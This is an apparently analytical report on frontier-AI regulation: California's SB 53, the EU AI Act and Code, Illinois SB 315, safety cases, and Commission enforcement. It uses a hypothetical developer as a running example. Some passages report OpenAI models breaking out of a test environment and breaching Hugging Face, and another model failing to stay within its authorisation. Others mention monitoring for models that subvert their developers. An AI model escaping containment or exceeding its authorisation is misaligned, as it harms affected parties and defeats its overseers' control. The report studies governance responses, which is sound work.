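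Anthropic also keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 of that policy, released in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 required Anthropic to justify this change only if the pledge was also part of its SB 53 framework.

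### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has

OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) quotes the conditions from a blog post the company published with the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no such clause.

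Suppose Larkfield adopts the same conditions, and a rival releases a similar model with filters that one attacker in ten gets past. Larkfield then weakens its own filters so that one attacker in 20 gets past them instead of one in 1,000. Its filters still let through half as many attackers as the rival's, but an attacker can try both models. If the chances of getting past each set of filters are independent, the share of attackers who get past at least one rises from about 10.1% to 14.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95).

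Larkfield would have to decide whether this increase is "meaningful", and the conditions set no numerical threshold. If Larkfield wrote the clause into its framework for SB 53, it could relax its safeguards without amending the framework. It would have less room to do so in Europe, where the EU AI Office takes a stricter position on marginal-risk clauses.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had just released. For large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The group alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place before deploying the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's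 new AI safety law*).

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. However, OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

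The text gives OpenAI some support, but not much. The framework's table mentions long-range autonomy, using the words "in conjunction with", in the column that describes the risk, but the next column, which lists the safeguards, contains no such condition. OpenAI can argue that safeguards against a risk are necessary only where that risk exists, but the Midas Project's reading is more natural. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

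Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the evidence was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on proxy tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage cyberattacks.

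OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because its tests had not demonstrated it. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not definitively prove the lack of autonomy. This objection succeeds only if the framework put the burden of proof on OpenAI, and the framework does not specify who bears it.

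OpenAI also conceded in the system card that it monitored internal use asynchronously, without checking the model's actions before they took effect. It wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against these risks. A court would therefore mainly have to decide whether the framework required more.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan wrote about the dispute again in July and reported no enforcement action. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. If that statement was wrong, the good-faith exception might still protect OpenAI, because a company can more easily defend its reading of a rule as reasonable when the rule is unclear.

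In the response Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed what the *Preparedness Framework* required but did not deny that SB 53 made the framework binding. A similar complaint about a newer model would be harder to bring because OpenAI's designated framework is now the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not contain the disputed clause.

### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that experts argued the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not answer her questions about this. One part of the Critical threshold requires a model to develop attacks "of all severity levels" on previously unknown flaws, and it was unclear whether the attacks on Hugging Face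 met that description. OpenAI could therefore dispute the classification even though its models had caused a breach.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a different model, Astra, still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response to both events. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra.

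OpenAI continued some Astra training under its strictest security controls. It is debatable whether this complied with the *Preparedness Framework*. The rule to halt applies to a model that reaches Critical, and OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached it. However, OpenAI had treated the same uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex as enough to apply the High safeguards. If the rule applied, OpenAI could continue only after specifying safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI described the new controls in detail in its post but did not say that they met that standard.

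SB 53 probably did not require the pauses, because OpenAI's designated framework contains no rule to halt development. OpenAI did not mention a legal duty in its post. The EU Code comes closer to requiring such pauses, because Measure 4.2 also covers development, but breaking a commitment in the Code does not automatically breach the AI Act. SB 53 did not require the public announcement of 7 August, although OpenAI may have had to include its assessment of risks from internal use in a confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services.

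On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It began a limited release two days later, with wider access to follow. Only a small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities. No law required the designation, but the release legally obliged OpenAI to publish a transparency report in California and comply with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If OpenAI could justify the remaining risk only by restricting the cyber capabilities, the framework required those restrictions, and SB 53 made them binding.

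Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at the end of September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its authorisation. The decision may have been voluntary. SB 53 would have required it if OpenAI had found that the remaining risk exceeded acceptable levels, because OpenAI's framework forbids deployment in that case. If OpenAI was unsure whether the risk was acceptable, the framework's wording leaves room for argument, but the Code's commitment would still have ruled out a release in the EU.

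OpenAI is revising the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If only the *Frontier Governance Framework* counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, OpenAI could weaken or delete the *Preparedness Framework*'s requirement to halt development without publishing the justification the Act requires.

### Does the law reward weak promises?

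A developer whose framework promises little is less likely to violate it. If Larkfield adopts a strict numerical limit and exceeds it, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million, while a competitor that promises only "appropriate" safeguards can release an equally risky model without penalty. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since developers can choose their own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI's designated framework omits the halt rule, which is consistent with this concern but does not show that OpenAI left the rule out to avoid liability.

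However, the penalty is too small to explain much of a large company's behaviour. A delayed release could cost Larkfield far more than $1 million, so the fine gives it little reason either to keep a strict promise or to avoid making one. Bad publicity may influence companies more. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its framework only because the framework was public and fairly specific. But the risk of bad publicity can also encourage companies to write vague promises, because critics find it harder to show that these have been broken.

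OpenAI's pauses in August are some evidence that companies restrain themselves without a legal order. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had been very costly and had delayed its research. But it acted after a widely reported breach, so the pauses are little evidence of what a company would do if only its own staff knew of a risk. Customers could also insist on strict frameworks, but nothing in the disputes over OpenAI's models shows that they do.

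The ban on false statements is the strongest reply to the objection, because it covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including promises outside its designated framework. If OpenAI's website kept the rule to halt development while the company secretly planned to ignore it, the state could sue over the misleading statement even if the rule was not binding. But the ban cannot make a developer promise more, so Larkfield could comply by truthfully announcing that it has no fixed limit and will decide case by case.

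Minimum requirements for what frameworks contain would address the objection more directly. The EU Code already has some, such as risk tiers and a safety margin. OpenAI uses the same document for the Code and SB 53, so its promises on risk tiers and a safety margin are now also enforceable in California.

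## Does any of these laws demand a safety case?

None of these laws requires a regulator to accept a safety case before a model is released. The EU Code's Model Report contains most parts of a safety case, but the Code is voluntary and each developer judges its own argument before release. California and New York require developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk, but not to prove that the risk is acceptable.

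### The parts of a safety case

A safety case must show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. For this it needs a claim, a stated context, an argument, evidence, and a treatment of the doubts that remain. For the release of Lark 4 to vetted laboratories, Larkfield could fill in these parts as follows:

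- The claim is that the release will cause at most one additional catastrophe in a million years.
- The context is that only vetted laboratories use the model, on Larkfield's own servers and with the better filters.
- The argument is that few people in these laboratories would attempt an attack, few of those would get past the filters, and most of the rest would fail even with the model's help.
- The evidence consists of vetting records, the results of attacks on the filters, and expert opinion on how much the model could help.
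- The doubts include stolen login details and attackers who are more skilled than the testers. Larkfield has to explain why its claim survives them.

A company can easily collect favourable test results and leave out the last part. Here that part could change the decision, because the highest estimate for this plan only just meets Larkfield's limit. If the company should expect a serious attempt every five years instead of every ten, that estimate doubles to one in 500,000 and the claim fails.

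### Britain's offshore rules

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and his 1990 report recommended that every offshore operator be required to submit a safety case. British regulators already required similar documents from nuclear plants and large chemical sites. Regulations of 1992 put his recommendation into effect, and the rules that later replaced them kept the principle.

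An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must show that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and taken measures to control them. After acceptance, it must follow the procedures in the case and review the whole document thoroughly at least every five years.

If the regulator is unsure whether the argument holds, it can withhold acceptance, and the installation stays shut. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the installation is dangerous. Under such a rule, Larkfield could not release Lark 4 to the public, but it might win acceptance for a release to the vetted laboratories.

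### Section 40 and the duty to do more

British law also puts a burden of proof on companies in criminal trials. Many duties under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 require an employer to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, a company charged with breaching such a duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did, on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard.

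British courts treat a precaution as reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose better filters would cost Larkfield $5 million a year and a catastrophe would cause $10 billion in damage. The lowest estimate for a public release with the current filters is one catastrophe in a million years, which makes the expected damage $10,000 a year. The better filters would cost 500 times that. The highest estimate is one in ten years, which makes the expected damage $1 billion a year, or 200 times the cost of the better filters. Larkfield can't prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate, so under a rule like section 40 it would have to install them.

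The prosecutor would first have to prove that Larkfield had exposed people to a risk. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that the Act concerns material risks, not trivial or hypothetical ones. But in a 1993 case against the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal had decided that a possibility of danger was enough, so the prosecutor there did not have to prove that legionella bacteria had escaped from the museum's cooling system. A case over Lark 4 might pass this stage, though Larkfield would certainly call the danger hypothetical.

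Larkfield would then have to prove that further precautions, such as restricting the model to vetted laboratories, would cost far too much for the risk they removed. It would still not have to prove that the remaining risk was acceptable. None of the three AI laws has an equivalent of section 40.

### The four texts compared

The table compares the parts of a safety case with Article 55, the Model Report and the two state laws. The offshore rules depend on the item in the last row, though it is not part of a safety case.

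| Part | Article 55 of the AI Act | Model Report under the Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | None prescribed | The systemic risks are acceptable | None prescribed | None prescribed |
| Context | Risks in the EU from development, release and use | The model and its expected use | Intended uses and general restrictions | As in California |
| Argument | None prescribed, but providers outside the Code must show that their means of compliance are adequate | Detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable | Framework describes how the developer approaches its decisions | Framework describes "in detail" how the developer handles them |
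| Evidence | Documented evaluations, including adversarial tests | All relevant test results, with sample inputs and outputs | Summaries of assessments and their results | As in California |
| Treatment of doubts | No express rule | Safety margin, and the conditions under which the justification lapses | No express rule, but a ban on misleading statements | As in California |
| Acceptance by a regulator before release | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

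In SB 53, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" so that the government and the public have accurate information. The Act follows this aim, so Larkfield can comply by accurately reporting a bad result, even though the same result would defeat a safety case.

### How close does the Model Report come?

A company could submit a complete safety case as its Model Report, but it could also submit much less, because the Code does not require it to link each step of its argument to evidence or to answer the best objections to its conclusion.

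The recitals of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, add that the detail of the documentation should be proportionate to the systemic risks. This standard is hard to apply when nobody knows how large the risks are. Larkfield could cite its lowest estimate to justify a short report. The better reading is that the detail required depends on how large the risks could be, because the Code also requires signatories to interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

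The main difference from the offshore rules is that Larkfield does not have to persuade a regulator to accept its Model Report before release. If the AI Office finds the argument weak, it may do so after people have started using Lark 4.

Larkfield could accept that burden voluntarily. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, its framework must describe whether, and by what process, input from outside actors, including governments, influences the decision to proceed. Larkfield may answer that it does not, or it could promise not to proceed until the AI Office has commented on its argument. If it used the same framework under SB 53, California could penalise it for breaking that promise.

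### Illinois and its auditors

A safety case is of limited use if only its author checks it. Under the Code, outside evaluators test the model but don't have to judge the developer's whole argument. Illinois has gone further on outside checks than California or New York. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Illinois governor signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and that the three states' laws are very similar apart from the Illinois audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

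As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds for large developers as SB 53. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework starts a year later, as does a large developer's duty to hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety and to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents.

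The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act, describes material deviations, and assesses internal controls. Section 10 covers the framework, the transparency report, the summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally, but the clause that creates the audit refers only to section 10, and incident reporting is in section 15.

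This audit mainly checks whether the developer followed its own rules. If Larkfield's framework allowed a release whenever the filters stopped eight in ten attackers, the auditor could confirm that they stopped nine in ten and find no deviation, even though the risk was still unknown. Readers could easily mistake the clean report for a finding that the model is safe.

Two parts of the Act could bring the auditor closer to judging safety. Section 10 bans misleading statements, so an auditor who finds that Larkfield called the risk "negligible" should check whether the company's evidence supported the word. The Act also lets developers comply through equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules require audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". This suggests legislators expected auditors to examine the assessments themselves. An auditor who took this view could criticise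 Larkfield for leaving out its highest estimates, but the Act does not let the auditor stop a release.

The audit is also annual, so Lark 4 could be on the market for months before an auditor reviewed it. Larkfield would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

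California's related measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, began as bills about who may check AI systems. The original SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury claims. Each body would have needed a plan for keeping the risks of the models it certified acceptable. That requirement is closer to a test of safety than the Illinois audit, but certification would have been voluntary. Early versions of AB 1405 would have required certain AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, but would not have defined what a developer must prove. If the final measures kept this approach, Larkfield could have Lark 4 certified but would not need a safety case to release it.

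### Proposals to require safety cases

Researchers proposed safety cases for frontier AI before any of these state laws existed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It presented safety cases as one way to do this, under both companies' own rules and government regulation.

In September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, but did not specify who should impose the requirement. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documentation it wants now may fall short of a full safety case.

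Under OpenAI's guidelines, a second member of the team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. An unconvinced regulator can stop an oil platform in much the same way, but OpenAI's reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model.

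The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. No AI law required these measures. But SB 53's ban on misleading statements probably applies to the announcement, so OpenAI would take a legal risk if it claimed to carry out the reviews but skipped them.

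OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. A safety case is meant to allow this kind of claim-by-claim testing. But OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can't publish findings based on conversations with employees unless it establishes them independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that they got less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

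At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he called for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and for independent tests with government authority to block models deemed unsafe. An authority that may block only models it deems unsafe could be powerless when there is too little evidence to judge a model. Another of his principles would place the burden on Larkfield, because companies could not train or deploy increasingly capable systems unless they met corresponding safety standards, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

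Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. This places the burden of proof more clearly on developers, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they did not specify how the thresholds would be enforced or what role governments would have. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist conceded that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more capable without crossing the threshold that requires its developer to prove its safeguards are adequate.

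### What if nobody can make a sound case?

A law that requires the impossible may amount to a ban. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An engineer who writes a safety case for an oil platform knows a great deal about how gas burns and steel fails, but Larkfield has no comparable knowledge of how much Lark 4 would help an attacker. If regulators demanded such knowledge, they might keep harmless and useful models off the market for years.

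Supporters of a requirement can reply that this is exactly when the law should demand a safety case. If the developer, who knows the model best, can't explain why its risk is acceptable, the public has little reason to accept it. A regulator would not let an operator open an offshore platform whose design was too complicated to analyse. This reply is persuasive where the possible harm is a pandemic, even if the requirement sometimes blocks a harmless model.

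A harder problem is that companies may produce unsound cases. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, and an independent adviser had been involved in the project. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who wrote the case had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. An AI developer under commercial pressure could make the same mistake after a few months without an incident, and a regulator without enough experts might accept its case.

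A requirement would work better if it let developers make narrower claims. Larkfield has no sound case for releasing Lark 4 to the public, but it may have one for releasing it to ten vetted laboratories. During training, a company can narrow its claim by isolating the model. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. It could then argue that the model can't reach anyone it might harm, without proving that the model is harmless. That argument would no longer hold once the model was connected to the internet, so OpenAI would need a new safety case before connecting it.

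## Can the European Commission stop a deployment?

The Commission has been able to stop a deployment since 2 August 2026. It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. In an emergency, it can also order a provider to keep a model off the market. It must justify each step, but it does not have to prove that the model's risk is unacceptable. By early December 2026, it had sent questions to developers but had apparently not stopped any model.

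### From a warning to an evaluation

Article 90 of the AI Act lets the scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel could probably issue an alert about Lark 4 despite the evidence gap, because it needs only a reasoned suspicion and can describe how the harm would happen. The Commission then decides whether to act.

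Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission if they suspect the model's provider of breaching Articles 53 to 55. Engineers and other insiders can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool.

Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, allows the Commission to request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to assess compliance. If the Commission asked for Larkfield's test results and full range of estimates, Larkfield would have to hand them over. It could truthfully answer that nobody knows how much Lark 4 would help an attacker. An incomplete or misleading answer could lead to a fine.

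Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, it can do this to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. The second ground is useful when evidence is missing, because the Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation. Its evaluators might find an easy way past Lark 4's filters that Larkfield's testers had missed, but they would be less likely to establish how many people would attempt an attack.

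The AI Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the Office's formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not sufficient.

### A close reading of Article 93

Article 93 contains the power to stop a deployment. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

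- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (point a);
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level (point b);
- restrict the availability of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it (point c).

Read literally, the conditions make it easier for the Commission to request that a model be withdrawn than to request a milder measure. Before it can request better filters for Lark 4, it must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. To request that Larkfield withdraw Lark 4, it only has to meet the general condition that the request is necessary and appropriate.

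Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 164* gives this reading some support because it connects mitigation measures to "identified systemic risks" but mentions restriction, withdrawal and recall without that condition.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) presents the powers as escalating steps, in which the AI Office can request measures when it identifies non-compliance or serious systemic risk, and withdrawal is for the most extreme case. Christoph does not discuss the difference in wording, but the word "necessary" supports this reading. A withdrawal is hardly necessary if better filters would be enough, and EU law generally requires authorities to choose the least restrictive measure that works. The Commission would struggle to show that filters were not enough without evaluating the model.

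The literal reading is still useful in some cases. If Larkfield refused evaluators access to Lark 4, the Commission could not complete the evaluation that point (b) requires, but it could request a restriction under point (c). Larkfield would therefore gain little from obstructing the evaluation.

Point (a) covers Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55. Article 53 deals with documentation and copyright, and Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative. The Commission can therefore use point (a) to request that Larkfield complete its technical documentation, but the wording does not let it request adversarial tests that Larkfield has skipped.

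The omission could be a drafting error. Article 91 names Articles 53 and 55, and Recital 164 treats requests for measures as a way to enforce providers' obligations in general. But legislators did not correct the wording when they amended the Act in July 2026.

The Commission has other ways to enforce Article 55. It can fine Larkfield for skipping the tests, run its own tests, or perhaps request a restriction until Larkfield completes the ones it skipped. But until an evaluation has raised a serious concern, the Commission has no mild remedy for a breach of Article 55.

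The Commission and the provider can also settle. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Larkfield could offer to limit Lark 4 to vetted laboratories, and neither side would then have to establish how dangerous a public release would be. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by offering remedies.

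### What if the provider refuses?

activeMind.legal's *Article 101* lists failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 among the grounds for a fine, so a provider cannot refuse the request without risking a penalty. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and a deliberate refusal would qualify. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

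Suppose Larkfield had a turnover of €2 billion last year and refuses to withdraw Lark 4. The maximum fine is €60 million, because three per cent of its turnover is more than the fixed limit of €15 million. The fixed limit applies when turnover is below €500 million.

For Larkfield, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of turnover (0.03 × 365). If withdrawing Lark 4 would cost €200 million, paying one fine would be cheaper than complying. The Commission could probably fine Larkfield again if it kept refusing, but Article 101 does not let the Commission itself switch off the model.

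Christoph writes that a lower cap on fines, 1% or €7.5 million, applies to companies that withhold information or deny access to a model. Article 101 contains no such lower cap, so these companies also face fines of up to 3%.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until someone can prove it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine. Such an order could last a long time for Lark 4 if compliance meant showing that the risk is acceptable.

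### The procedural rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code, and the servers that host it, along with every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Larkfield could not limit the evaluators to the public version of Lark 4 if that would materially impede the evaluation, so they could test the model without its filters.

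The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must consider matters such as shared ownership and any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. This rule could be hard to apply because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. The provider may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

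Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider then also gets access to the Commission's file. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see unredacted documents, though not the Commission's internal ones.

These rights apply to fines. For a request under Article 93, the Act refers to an older EU regulation on market surveillance, which requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally to give the company at least ten working days to respond first. An authority can skip this step if the matter is too urgent.

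The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended. An information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. Larkfield could therefore skip a test and still be fined for it long after replacing Lark 4.

### Emergency orders

Article 5(3) of the final text of the regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the Act appears on first examination to have been breached. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

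An evidence gap alone does not meet these conditions, because not knowing a model's risk does not infringe Article 55. If Larkfield had tested Lark 4 competently and used the best available filters, the Commission might find no apparent breach. If Larkfield had released the model with filters far weaker than its competitors', the Commission could argue that the company had failed to mitigate a possible systemic risk. The Commission would also have to show urgency, but the text requires only a *risk* of serious damage, so the possibility of a pandemic might be enough even if nobody can estimate its probability.

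Larkfield could challenge the rule itself. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, but an implementing regulation cannot add an important new power to the law it implements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that Article 5(3) only determines how it does so in an emergency. Larkfield could also point out that Article 101 does not expressly mention fines for breaking an interim order. Only the EU courts can settle these points.

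### How long would a stop take?

Neither the Act nor the regulation sets a deadline for the whole process, but the first round of enforcement gives some idea of the pace. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026. By 9 November, about 11 weeks later, it had received every company's answers but was still analysing them, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. A request to one company about one model could take less time.

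The table gives rough estimates for Lark 4. The evaluation estimate includes time for the Commission to consult the Board, find experts, obtain access and run tests. The tests alone would probably take at least 20 business days, the Code's usual minimum.

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Request information and study the answers | 6 to 12 weeks |
| Evaluate the model | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Hold a structured dialogue (optional) | 0 to 4 weeks |
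| Hear the provider and request a withdrawal | 3 to 6 weeks |
| Total | 17 to 38 weeks |

The ordinary route would therefore take about four to nine months. If Lark 4 were publicly available with its current filters during that time, the expected number of catastrophes before the request arrived would be 0.03 to 0.07 under the highest defensible estimate (one catastrophe in ten years) and less than one millionth under the lowest estimate.

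If the Commission relied on the literal reading of point (c) and skipped the evaluation, it might need only three to six weeks. An interim order could take days if the Commission already had a damaging Model Report. None of these routes would help much if Larkfield had published Lark 4's weights.

A fine for refusing would take much longer. Christoph points to the EU's Digital Services Act, whose duties began applying to the largest online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

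### Who has to prove what?

The Code requires Larkfield to justify releasing Lark 4, but once the model is on the market, the Commission has to justify any intervention.

| Decision | Who must justify it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Release under the Code | Larkfield | The systemic risks are acceptable |
| Request for mitigation | Commission | An evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern |
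| Request for withdrawal | Commission | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate |
| Interim order | Commission | An apparent infringement, and urgency because of a risk of serious damage |
| Fine | Commission | An infringement or a refusal, intentional or negligent |

The Commission can have a "serious and substantiated concern" without proof that the risk is unacceptable. Its evaluators might find that Lark 4 gives expert-level answers on pathogens and that one attacker in ten gets past its filters. Larkfield would reply that nobody has shown these answers would make an attack succeed. The Commission could accept that and still have a substantiated concern, because it would have evidence for two of the three conditions for a catastrophe and good reason to worry about the third.

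If Larkfield challenged a binding decision in the EU courts, the Commission would have to defend its reasoning and evidence. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not conclusively shown that its use made human infections harder to treat. The court held that authorities may act before a risk is fully proven, but not when it is purely hypothetical. If the judges applied the same standard to Larkfield, the Commission could probably defend a request for better filters. A complete withdrawal would be harder to defend if a release to vetted laboratories would have been safe enough.

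The Commission can avoid much of this argument by showing a breach of procedure, such as a skipped test or a report that leaves out successful attacks. A provider that has not signed the Code also bears part of the burden, because it has to justify its own means of compliance.

### The first requests for information

Sources disagree on when the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

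One set of requests, on safety and security, went to developers of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a simple request about certain AI *systems*. Article 101 makes no such exception for requests about general-purpose models, so a provider that ignored one because of its title would risk a fine.

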